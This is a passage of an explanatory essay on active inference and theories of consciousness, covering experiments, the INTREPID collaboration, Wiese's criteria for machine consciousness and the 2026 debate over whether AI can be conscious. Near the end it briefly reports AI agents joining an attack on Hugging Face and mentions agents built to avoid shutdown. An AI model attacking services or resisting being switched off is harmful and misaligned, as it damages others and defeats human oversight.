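Whyte and colleagues also took an existing model of how people process sound patterns and extended it to sleep and anaesthesia. In the usual experiment, people hear groups of five tones. If the fifth tone differs from the first four, it evokes an early "mismatch" response. But if most groups end with a different tone, listeners come to expect it, and five identical tones become surprising. People who are awake and notice the unexpected pattern produce a late response resembling the P3b.

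The model produces the late response only if its deeper level follows a pattern across many groups of tones. In simulated non-REM sleep, this level hardly updates its beliefs, so the late response disappears. Melanie Strauss and colleagues had already found this loss in sleeping people in 2015, so the simulation explains known data. Drugs that alter only acetylcholine or only noradrenaline could in principle test the model's account of the two kinds of sleep.

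Strauss and colleagues found that the late response was also missing in REM sleep, when people often dream. Its absence therefore can't show that experience has stopped, and may mean only that the sleeper is no longer following outside events.

### Does the cortex signal prediction errors?

In Strauss and colleagues' experiment, part of the early mismatch response persisted during sleep, but a peak they associated with prediction error did not. The two parts are hard to separate because neurons that have just responded to a tone respond less when it repeats. A new tone can therefore evoke a larger response even if nothing in the brain predicted the old one. Responses to a missing sound are better evidence for prediction because there is no new tone to evoke them. But a scalp recording can't easily show whether separate neurons send the predictions and the errors.

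In a 2020 review, Walsh and colleagues wrote that the predictions unique to these models are methodologically very difficult to test. Hodson, Mehta and Smith concluded in a 2023 review that existing studies offer modest support for predictive coding, and that models in which the brain simply detects features could explain some of the positive results. They also found that most studies of active inference fitted models to behaviour without testing the theory against alternatives, such as simpler kinds of reinforcement learning.

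A study of visual neglect shows why a theory's predictions need to be specific. People with neglect, usually after damage to the right side of the brain, are unaware of things on their left. In 2018 Parr and Friston simulated this with an agent that acted as if it had nothing more to learn from the left side, so it never looked there. Whyte and colleagues infer from this model that healthy people's brain responses should grow as a scene becomes familiar. In 2019 Parr and colleagues recorded magnetic fields from people's brains and found larger responses when the scene was more predictable. The responses were strongest in the deep layers of the cortex, but the researchers had built that into their analysis.

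This was a real test, done after the model was developed. But the framework predicts smaller responses to an expected image in one task and larger responses to a familiar scene in another. There is a principled reason for the difference, since expecting a face is not the same as being sure how scenes produce sensations. Still, evidence that familiarity changes brain activity supports the framework only if the model predicted the direction of the change in advance.

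### Reward against information in binocular rivalry

Whyte and colleagues place two further predictions closest to the core of their theory, because both depend on perception involving a choice between policies. The first concerns binocular rivalry. If one eye is shown a face and the other a house, people usually see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again. Traditional models explain the switches by random noise and by fatigue in the neurons that represent the current image. In Parr and others' 2019 active inference model, attention causes the switches. While the agent attends to one image, it becomes less certain about the other, until it can learn more by switching.

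To see how reward affects how long each image lasts, suppose the agent switches when the other image scores 0.4 nats better, and uncertainty about the unattended image adds 0.2 nats a second to its score. Without a reward, each lasts 2 seconds. If seeing the face also adds a reward of 0.2 nats, the face lasts 3 seconds and the house only 1. If uncertainty about the house grew by 0.3 nats a second instead, the extra information gained by switching would offset the reward, and the face would again last 2 seconds.

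Researchers knew that reward makes an image dominate and that distraction slows the switching before the model explained these findings. The model also reproduces Levelt's laws, a set of regularities from 1965 about how the strength of the images affects the switching. One is that perception switches faster when both images have more contrast, which happens in the model because the agent becomes sure of a clear image sooner. The new prediction, which Whyte and colleagues consider easy to test, is that reward should cause violations of Levelt's laws.

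A model based only on neural fatigue and noise gives no reason to expect such violations, so this prediction distinguishes between theories, but it doesn't favour active inference over reinforcement learning accounts of rivalry, which also include reward. The experimenters would also need to tell what people see without asking them, for example from their eye movements, because people might be quicker to report an image that earns them money.

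### Looking for a vanished face

The second prediction is that a stimulus should enter awareness sooner when someone chooses to look at it than when it produces the same pattern on the retina without that choice. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes the planned test, which uses motion-induced blindness, an illusion in which an object still on the screen vanishes from awareness while a pattern moves around it.

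1. The participant looks at a dot in the centre of a rotating pattern of crosses, with a face 9 degrees to one side.
2. When the face seems to vanish, the participant presses a button.
3. Between half a second and a second later, the dot changes colour. In the active condition, the participant looks towards where the face was. In the passive condition, the participant keeps looking at the dot while the computer moves the whole display along the path of an earlier eye movement, which brings the face to the centre of gaze.
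4. The participant presses a key when the face reappears.

In a second version, the computer removes the face once it comes within a certain distance of the centre of gaze, and adjusts this distance until the participant notices the face about half the time. Active inference predicts that people who move their eyes will notice the face even if the computer removes it at a greater distance. The researchers plan to stop at 55 usable participants.

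According to the theory being tested, conscious content can't change without active inference. The experiment can't test this directly, because Robinson and colleagues count any policy-guided control of precision, anywhere in the brain, as active inference, and say that removing all of it might leave a person unconscious. They therefore test a weaker consequence, that reducing active inference should slow the change.

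Their definition also makes one possible result hard to interpret. Preparing an eye movement may make people more alert, and alertness could bring the face back sooner. The researchers will measure pupil size and heart rate to adjust for this. But active inference treats alertness as a form of mental action, so its supporters could count even that result as evidence for it. The brain also becomes less sensitive to visual input during an eye movement, a difference between the conditions that remains even after matching what reaches the retina. This should make the active condition harder, so a positive result would be stronger evidence, while a negative one would be easier to explain away.

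### INTREPID

The experiment belongs to INTREPID, a collaboration in which supporters of three theories agreed on tests and recorded their predictions beforehand. Friston leads the team for active inference, and Tononi the team for integrated information theory. Cyriel Pennartz represents neurorepresentationalism, another predictive theory. He thinks consciousness arises when the brain combines information from several senses into a rich representation of the current situation. In his view, action and attention can help to form this representation but aren't necessary. The project's funder, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, says in *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness (INTREPID)* (2025) that the theorists may not change their predictions once an experiment has started. A second laboratory will repeat each experiment.

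The other experiments concern how the brain produces the experience of space. In integrated information theory, experience depends on what the parts of a system could do to one another, so a silent neuron that could have fired differs from one that can't fire. *Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics* (Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned test of this in mice. A mouse sees two striped patches, one on each side, and licks a spout to show whether the midpoint between them is to its left or right. On some trials, the researchers use light to disable the neurons in the left visual cortex that aren't responding to the patches.

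Integrated information theory predicts that the mouse will be unable to locate the right-hand patch, even if the disabled neurons were already silent. Neurorepresentationalism predicts this only if the neurons had been active enough to influence other areas. Active inference predicts no such loss, but if the neurons had some background activity, it is compatible with faster responses and with either better or worse judgments, which makes its prediction hard to refute.

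In pilot recordings from two mice, a grey screen kept background activity statistically indistinguishable from zero. A black screen produced a little activity, but switching that activity off had no detectable effect on a connected area. Switching off the activity produced by a screen of random grey squares did have an effect, so the researchers can probably create all three levels of activity they need.

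The remaining experiment uses human participants and tests whether space looks distorted around the eye's natural blind spot, where the brain's wiring is different. Robinson and colleagues summarise the main predictions as follows, with each team's confidence in brackets.

| Experiment | Integrated information theory | Neurorepresentationalism | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling inactive neurons in mice | Spatial perception changes (high) | No change (high) | No change (medium) |
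| Judging space around the blind spot | Distortion (medium) | Distortion or no change (high) | No change (medium) |
| Looking for a vanished face | Returns sooner or no difference (low) | Returns sooner or no difference (medium) | Returns sooner (high) |

The eye-movement experiment could provide stronger evidence against active inference than for it. Suppose the probability that the face returns sooner is 90% under active inference and 50% under a rival theory. A faster return would then be only 1.8 times as likely under active inference as under the rival, while finding no difference would be five times as likely under the rival.

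*Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by supporters of all three theories, discusses how to combine the experiments' results into a single measure of support. It distinguishes between predictions that come from a theory's core and those that depend on additional assumptions, which a supporter could give up more easily. Both experiments on space test the core of integrated information theory but mostly do not test active inference's claims about action. If silencing the neurons has no effect, that will count against integrated information theory but will not show that consciousness requires action.

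As of October 2026, the consortium does not appear to have published results from any of the main experiments. Robinson and colleagues were still collecting data when their protocol appeared in December 2025, and the project's own page, the University of Amsterdam's *INTREPID*, lists no findings. The results may not persuade the theorists themselves, though they might persuade other researchers. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* reports the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's point that such collaborations can be valuable even if none of the adversaries changes their mind.

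### Free energy and integrated information in small agents

Other researchers have asked whether active inference is compatible with Tononi's integrated information theory, which uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how much a system's parts do as a whole beyond what they do separately. In *Phi fluctuates with surprisal*, Olesen, Waade and colleagues (2023) studied simulated agents that evolved over many generations. As the agents became fitter and more integrated, their observations became less surprising. Within individual trials, surprise and the measures of integration fluctuated together.

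*Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* tests the connection in agents that learn by active inference. Each agent has two sensors, moves around a track for 50,000 steps, and prefers not to touch the walls. The researchers trained 1,000 agents at each of three sizes, with two, three or four yes-or-no internal variables. Lower free energy went with higher integration, especially in larger agents, but the relationship was strong only for a simple measure related to an early version of Tononi's theory. Of two measures from the latest version, one had rank correlations with momentary surprise between 0 and −0.2, and the other had correlations around 0. The researchers conclude that free energy seems to be related to integration but not necessarily to the amount of consciousness as Tononi's theory defines it.

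Free energy was also a poor predictor of how well the agents did. In the largest agents, its rank correlation with avoiding the walls was −0.07, so it accounted for about half a per cent of the differences in rank. A few agents had very low free energy but spent nearly all their time stuck against a wall, presumably because a stuck agent can easily predict what it will sense. This is a version of the dark room problem, and it arose even though the designers had given the agents a preference for staying clear of the walls. Excluding the agents that were stuck more than 98% of the time strengthened the correlation to a still modest −0.27.

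These agents are tiny because calculating Φ quickly becomes impractical as a system grows. Olesen and colleagues put the usual limit at about ten elements. Researchers also have no reports of experience from such agents to compare the two quantities with.

### Could an experiment test the link to feeling?

Nearly all these experiments concern which stimuli people notice and when, and none tests whether staying alive has anything to do with feeling. The eye-movement study by Robinson and colleagues avoids feeling as far as possible. It uses only faces with neutral expressions and records heart rate to adjust for its effects, although heart rate would be more relevant than the faces to a theory that starts from the regulation of the body.

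Some models connect the body with perception. In 2022 Allen and colleagues simulated an agent whose vision was more precise in some phases of its heartbeat than in others. Arousing images made its heart speed up, as they do in people, and reducing the precision of its heart signals gave it false beliefs about its body. But the agent's survival didn't depend on its heart, and the model reproduced existing findings.

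Binocular rivalry, in which each eye is shown a different image, could provide a closer test. Suppose seeing one of the images earned a thirsty person a sip of water. If that image dominated more before the person drank than afterwards, a bodily need would be influencing what the person saw, which would support the idea that regulation shapes the contents of consciousness. It would not test premise 4, because a system that plans could show the same effect without feeling thirsty.

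Air hunger might allow a better test. Experimenters could raise carbon dioxide by the same amount in two groups of volunteers and tell only one group exactly when relief would come. If feeling registers uncertainty about meeting a need, as Solms claims, the informed group should feel less air hunger. If it registers the condition of the body, as Damasio claims, both groups should feel about the same amount. Knowing when relief will come also makes people less afraid, so the volunteers would have to rate air hunger and fear separately.

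## Simulating a conscious system and being one

The air-hunger experiment would rely on volunteers who can say how they feel, and nobody doubts that they feel something. Suppose a programmer wrote the generative model of one volunteer's brain and body, and a computer minimised the model's free energy step by step as the simulated carbon dioxide rose. The program would output reports of severe air hunger, but it isn't obvious that anything would be suffering.

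Computational functionalism holds that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware, so the simulated volunteer would feel something if the program captured those computations. The view grew out of work by the philosopher Hilary Putnam in the 1960s, and Seth complains that many people now assume it without argument. Under Seth's biological naturalism, by contrast, consciousness depends on being alive, so the simulated volunteer would feel nothing unless the computer were in some sense alive.

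The free energy principle doesn't settle the matter, because a modeller can describe the volunteer and the program as minimising the same quantity. The philosopher Wanja Wiese has still tried to use the principle to find a difference between them.

### Wiese's criterion

Wiese (2024) starts from a weak form of computationalism. He assumes that certain computations accompany consciousness in living organisms and are enough for it there, but he does not assume that they would be enough in a machine. A machine may need something more, which he looks for in how organisms carry out their computations.

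He uses the two descriptions of internal states from Markovian monism, one physical and one in terms of beliefs. The physical description determines the beliefs, but different physical states can encode the same beliefs, because the description in terms of beliefs leaves out physical detail. If a belief depends only on the average firing rate of two neurons, rates of 10 and 20 spikes a second encode the same belief as 15 and 15. A computer could encode it by storing the number 15.

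Wiese's criterion is that a system's physical dynamics must entail computational dynamics that include the computations that go with consciousness. He argues that every conscious organism covered by the free energy principle meets this criterion. The principle lets us describe the organism's physical activity as minimising free energy. Wiese assumes that consciousness helps organisms survive, perhaps by making some kinds of learning possible. If so, the processes behind consciousness are among those that keep surprise low, and a free-energy description of them will include the computations that go with consciousness.

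That last step is weaker than it looks because the description leaves out physical details, such as the electric fields around neurons, that could be what matters for experience. Wiese avoids this problem by assuming from the start that the description captures at least some crucial differences between conscious and unconscious organisms. He also accepts that living things must keep surprise low to survive, which is true only if surprise is calculated from the right probabilities.

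From the criterion he derives four conditions that conscious organisms meet and most current computers don't.

1. **Implementation.** The system's hardware strongly constrains the relevant computations.
2. **Energy.** The computations use little energy compared with current computers.
3. **Causal flow.** Causes and effects among the states in the computation match those among the system's physical states.
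4. **Existence.** The system continues to exist partly because it performs these computations.

### Mortal computation

The implementation and energy conditions draw on an idea that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton named mortal computation in 2022. Ordinary computation is immortal because a program can outlive any machine it runs on. Engineers can copy the weights of a trained language model to a thousand machines and get the same model on each. Copying the strengths of one person's neural connections into another person's brain would be useless because the two brains are wired differently, so what a brain has learned is lost when it dies.

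Immortal computation takes energy because a digital computer has to keep correcting errors in its 1s and 0s. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single high-end AI chip can draw 700. Seth infers that brains are too efficient to be performing immortal computations. If they compute at all, their computations probably can't be separated from their own cells. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could copy a brain's computations exactly, but a weaker reason to think that consciousness requires exactly those computations.

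Wiese doesn't think machines have to meet either condition. Consciousness may have evolved several times, in animals with very different nervous systems, so any limits the body places on the capacity for it must be very general. An ordinary computer's design also limits which computations it can finish in a reasonable time, so computers would meet a weak version of the implementation condition. Natural selection explains why brains are energy-efficient, but a machine with a large enough power supply wouldn't need to be.

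Mortal computation doesn't require life either. Seth describes work by Adrian Thompson, who used simulated evolution to configure chips for various tasks. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components lay relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on room temperature, though nobody has suggested that they felt it. Thompson tried to overcome this dependence by evolving his chips in fridges set at different temperatures.

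### Having something to lose

The existence condition is closest to the original argument from staying alive. Wiese and Friston (2021), in *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle*, give the example of a digital assistant that can answer any question sensibly. It would still exist if it answered with nonsense, whereas an animal that kept misjudging its need for oxygen would die. Even if a company soon deleted an assistant that talked nonsense, the deletion would depend on the company's decision, and the computer would survive.

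Wiese thinks this condition may be too strong. It excludes every agent in a virtual world, even one that has to find virtual food, because the computer keeps running whether or not the agent starves. It would also let us conclude that we aren't living in a computer simulation, which seems like more than a theory of consciousness should be able to show.

Locked-in syndrome also raises a more ordinary problem. Some people with it are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed, and rely on a ventilator and a feeding tube, so their conscious thoughts contribute very little to keeping them alive. A defender could say that a brain like theirs normally keeps its owner alive, but then the condition for consciousness concerns the kind of brain someone has rather than what that brain is doing now.

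### The processor in the middle

Wiese defends only the causal-flow condition as a plausible requirement for machines. In an animal, the neurons that encode an estimate of body temperature receive signals from the sensors and send signals towards the muscles and blood vessels. The physical states that carry the estimate therefore also take part in these exchanges. Most computers have a von Neumann architecture, in which a memory stores the data and a separate processor does the calculating. If such a computer simulates the burrow animal's predictive coding network, one step goes as follows.

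1. One memory location holds the estimate, 38, and another holds the sensor reading, 36.
2. The processor fetches both numbers, along with the prior expectation of 38.
3. It calculates that the estimate should fall at a rate of 2, and subtracts 0.2 for a step lasting a tenth of a time unit.
4. It writes the result, 37.8, back to the location that held the estimate.

The memory location that holds the sensor reading affects the one that holds the estimate only through the processor. If the computer also simulates the burrow, the air temperature is another stored number, and it too affects the sensor reading only through the processor. The processor comes between every pair of stored states, whereas in the animal the skin comes between the air and the brain.

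A critic could define the memory locations that encode the beliefs as the computer's internal states, and these would have their own Markov blanket. Wiese and Friston reply that this blanket depends on how the computer works and won't change to match a bat's blanket when the computer simulates a bat, or a cell's when it simulates a cell. This shows that the computer isn't organised like what it simulates, but not that the difference matters for experience.

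Wiese argues that it does matter, using the example of detaching a brain. A surgeon with impossible skills could move a brain into a vat, and later into another body, without changing its internal structure. The same would be true if silicon chips had replaced the brain's neurons one by one. But if one computer simulates both an agent and its world, no separate part of the hardware is the agent's brain, so there is nothing to remove and put into a robot. One could copy the program to the robot's computer, but that would leave the original hardware behind.

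Wiese connects this with the remark that a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet. A common reply is that it would wet the people in the simulation, so whether the storm counts as real depends on whether the observer is inside or outside. Wiese thinks this can't be right for consciousness, because whether an agent feels something shouldn't depend on who is looking. He therefore asks whether the agent's hardware could interact with our world as it does with its own. He admits that he has no conclusive argument against someone who thinks moving the software is enough.

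But an agent can be detachable without having a matching causal flow. Suppose the agent runs on one computer and its world on another, connected by a cable. Someone could unplug the agent's computer and connect it to a robot's cameras and motors without changing anything inside it. The agent is therefore detachable, yet a processor still mediates between all its stored states. Wiese's argument thus supports, at most, the odd requirement that a conscious agent mustn't share its hardware with its surroundings.

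### Chips, robots and simulated worlds

The table applies the two conditions that Wiese takes more seriously to some artificial systems, with a human brain for comparison.

| System | Causal flow | Existence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer simulating an agent and its world | No | No |
| Robot controlled by an ordinary computer | No | Only if its decisions keep it running |
| Neuromorphic chip with simulated inputs | Possibly | No |
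| Robot with a neuromorphic chip that finds its own power | Possibly | To some extent |
| Human brain | Yes | Usually |

Neuromorphic chips imitate the physical organisation of nervous systems. Some communicate by spikes, and some use continuous voltages instead of 1s and 0s. If one physical unit carried the burrow animal's estimate, others carried the errors, and wires connected them directly, the network would have roughly the causal flow of a nervous system. But in some digital designs, a single circuit takes turns calculating for hundreds of artificial neurons, so the causal flow again passes through a small processor. Whether a chip has the causal flow of a nervous system therefore depends on design details that its users may never notice.

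A robot controlled by an ordinary computer is an awkward case for Wiese. It has real sensors and motors, and its beliefs are about the real world. Suppose engineers replace its processor with a neuromorphic chip and its behavior stays exactly the same. According to the causal-flow condition, the robot could be conscious only after the replacement. A functionalist will ask why a change that affects nothing the robot does, remembers or reports should make consciousness possible.

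### Seth's case for life

Functionalists have long argued from a similar replacement. In their thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons, one by one, with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did, so the person's behaviour never changes. It seems implausible that their experience would fade while they went on insisting that everything looks normal, so functionalists conclude that silicon can support consciousness.

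Seth replies that the silicon parts probably can't exist. Neurons signal to one another partly with nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses freely through cell membranes, so a silicon part would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons may also fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals. A silicon part has no such chemicals to clear, so to fire at the same moments, it would have to track the metabolism of the cell it replaced. Block adds that the thought experiment assumes its conclusion. If experience depends on the material, it would change as the replacement went on, even if the person didn't notice.

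These are good reasons to doubt the thought experiment as a guide to real brains, but they don't show that the chemistry matters for experience as well as for firing. Seth therefore also makes a positive case, based on his view that human experience depends on predictions that evolved to regulate the body. Every neuron, not just every organ, has to maintain itself to stay alive, and Seth thinks the free energy principle describes this self-maintenance as well as perception. If so, it is hard to find a level at which the prediction could continue without life.

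The weakest part of this argument is the link between metabolism and perception. Seth suggests that the free energy involved in each may physically be the same thing, though he notes that researchers disagree about what that means. One of his reasons is Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. But the same minimum applies to a laptop at that temperature, so the principle links information to physics in general rather than to life.

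Seth also separates two versions of his claim. The more modest one is that we can understand human consciousness only in light of our being alive. The stronger one is that consciousness depends on a living substrate. He considers the modest version easier to defend. It doesn't rule out a conscious machine, because something that isn't alive might be conscious in a way that needs a different explanation. The stronger version would rule one out, though Seth allows that life needn't be based on carbon. He thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or more like living things.

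### The exchange of late 2026

In October 2026 Seth restated the case in *Nature* with the philosopher Ned Block and with Tononi, in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*. They accept that language models can imitate thought and feeling very well. According to the neuroscientist Steve Fleming, who replied on 1 December, they argue that intelligence isn't consciousness, that there are good reasons to doubt computational functionalism, and that several theories tie consciousness to a particular substrate. They conclude that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, and that researchers should assume by default that it isn't.

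The co-authors agree for different reasons, which come from their own theories. Tononi's integrated information theory doesn't require life, so a machine with the right causal structure could in principle satisfy it. This makes his position closer to Wiese's causal-flow condition than to Seth's biological naturalism.

In *Unconscious by default?*, Fleming (2026) criticises how Seth and colleagues distinguish intelligence from consciousness. He argues that they define intelligence so broadly, as doing things or performing functions, that anything a psychologist could measure in a machine counts as intelligence, and no experiment could provide evidence that the machine was conscious. Yet by comparing conscious with unconscious processing in people, researchers have linked consciousness to functions such as making information widely available and judging one's own performance. Researchers can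 test machines for these functions too.

The objection to the definition is fair, but the human tests work because people have similar brains and researchers can check the tests against what people say about their experience. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing about experience, so even if it says the right things, that is much weaker evidence of consciousness. Fleming agrees that fluent language can mislead us. He thinks we may be able to expose imitations of consciousness, much as we could expose a chess program that failed when someone added a row to the board.

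Fleming and the philosopher Nicholas Shea had also replied to Seth's earlier paper. They argued that if biological detail matters for consciousness, it might equally matter for planning or imagination, and that whether it does is an empirical question. It seems arbitrary to say that only consciousness depends on biological detail. Seth allows that some forms of intelligence may depend on biology, but he thinks a good enough simulation of intelligence can be real intelligence, because intelligence consists in what a system does. For example, two programs that play chess against each other really are playing chess.

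The disagreement is partly about whether consciousness is like chess, where a simulated game is a real game, or like rain, which a simulation doesn't produce. The examples can't settle which. Seth and Fleming use the same historical analogy for different purposes. Biologists once wondered whether living things contained a special vital force, and stopped wondering as they explained more of what living things do. Seth hopes that explaining how experience depends on the living body will remove the mystery in the same way. Fleming expects the concept of consciousness to change, until sorting things into "conscious" and "not conscious" no longer seems very useful.

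The Cambridge philosopher Tom McClelland thinks both sides go beyond the evidence. According to SciTechDaily's *We May Never Know if AI Is Conscious, Says Cambridge Philosopher*, he sees no evidence that the right computation is enough for consciousness or that consciousness is essentially biological. He therefore recommends remaining agnostic, possibly permanently.

### Building machines with needs

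In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed that engineers make machines more vulnerable. A conventional robot has a hard shell and pursues goals that someone else has chosen. Man and Damasio suggested building soft robots that have sensors throughout their skin and must keep their own bodies within safe limits. They thought such machines might develop something equivalent to feelings and would behave more flexibly in unfamiliar surroundings.

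In 2022 they and Hartmut Neven tested part of the idea in software. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, and made the speed at which a network's artificial neurons learned depend on which digits it recognised. A network that misread a digit could therefore impair itself. When the researchers kept changing which label went with which image, these vulnerable networks adapted better than ordinary ones. This is decent evidence that having something at stake can help a system to learn. But what was at stake was a number in a program, and no change to it would have harmed the computer.

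At the end of *The Hidden Spring*, Solms proposed building an artificial agent with no purpose except to keep itself going. His more recent work with George Grimbly and others describes an agent with several needs. If Solms is right that feeling is what ranks competing needs in unfamiliar situations, a program that really did this would feel something. Seth would expect it to feel nothing, since it isn't alive. Under Wiese's causal-flow condition, the program couldn't be conscious if it ran on an ordinary computer either.

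If the agent survived in places its designers never prepared it for, that would show that the design works. It would also support Solms's account of what feeling is for, especially if simpler agents failed at the same task. It wouldn't show that the agent feels anything, because a reinforcement learning agent with several needs might do just as well.

A better test might look for behaviour that serves only a feeling. Zebrafish return to the part of a tank where they have received drugs such as cocaine, although the drugs don't help them survive. This is fairly good evidence that the drugs feel good to them, partly because their brain chemistry is much like ours. But an artificial agent could pass the same test for reasons that don't require feeling. The burrow animal's best-scoring policy, for example, was to numb its sensors.

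A vulnerable body doesn't close the gap between simulating a conscious system and being one either. Nave's sunlight-seeking robot could have soft skin that tears and still not rebuild itself as a cell does. If consciousness requires self-production, Man and Damasio's machines would need something like a metabolism, and it is debatable whether they would still be machines.

### Current language models

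Language models illustrate the generality problem. Engineers train them to reduce their average surprise at the next word or part of a word, in the same statistical sense of "surprise" that free energy bounds. The models do this extremely well, but nothing like a body temperature or a blood sugar level depends on how well they predict.

Most of these authors doubt that the models are conscious. In 2025 Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at the company Anthropic, put the chance that chatbots were already conscious at 15%. Seth, in *The illusion of conscious AI*, puts the odds of real artificial consciousness on current trajectories much lower. He points out that people wonder whether the chatbot Claude is conscious but don't wonder the same about AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He thinks language makes the difference. The philosopher Susan Schneider, in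 *Don’t mistake chatbot intelligence for consciousness*, also doubts that chatbots are conscious, and attributes their talk of inner lives to the human writing they learned from.

More capable AI hasn't changed the minds of those who think consciousness requires biology. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents built by OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks consciousness needs the large-scale rhythms of a nervous system. In Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn't Human-Like?* (2026), he says such agents can do extraordinary things without the beginnings of an inner life. Fleming, however, doubts both the claim that AI obviously isn't conscious and the claim that it probably already is.

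Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. These figures show what the people building AI expect, but knowing about AI doesn't make them experts on consciousness.

### Could a machine with needs be harmed?

In SciTechDaily's report, McClelland separates being conscious from having experiences that feel good or bad. A self-driving car that consciously saw the road would be remarkable, but he thinks it would raise no ethical problem unless it also felt something about where it was going. By this standard, machines with needs deserve more attention than chatbots. If Solms's theory is true and his agent works, the agent will have bad feelings whenever it becomes less certain of meeting a need. Because it is software, someone could make a million copies of it and leave all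 their needs unmet.

Fleming suggests that moral status may depend on biological features such as frailty and the need for homeostasis, and not on consciousness at all. On this view, people could accept that a machine has all the psychology of a conscious being and still owe it nothing. But a bacterium is frail and has to regulate itself, and hardly anyone thinks that boiling water wrongs the bacteria in it. Frailty seems to matter morally mainly in beings that mind what happens to them.

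Being wrong about whether machines feel could do harm either way. If people wrongly believe that machines feel, companies can exploit their sympathy, and Seth and colleagues worry that concern will be diverted from people and animals who certainly can suffer. *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth's essay in Noema, adds that if we gave machines rights, we might be unable to turn them off even when they acted against our interests. Schneider warns that if people wrongly deny that machines feel, they could cause suffering on an industrial scale. Seth's essay also suggests that treating machines that seem conscious as if they felt nothing could brutalise us, even if they do feel nothing.

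Which systems to worry about depends on the theory. A functionalist has most reason to watch the programs with the most humanlike organisation. A biological naturalist can mostly ignore those but has to think harder about the neurons in dishes, because they are alive. Schneider reports that the company Cortical Labs is now installing such cultures in data centres. She argues that these cultures and neuromorphic systems deserve more scrutiny than chatbots, though she doesn't claim that the cultures are conscious.

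Seth advises against trying to create artificial consciousness at all. Solms wants to try, but wrote in *The Hidden Spring* that if he succeeded, he would switch the machine off and then ask scientists, philosophers and others whether anyone should switch it on again. That is a sensible precaution, though the agent would have been built to avoid being switched off. A sudden shutdown might involve no suffering, but on Solms's theory an agent that expected it would feel worse and worse as its chances of survival fell, so it would probably be kinder not to warn it.
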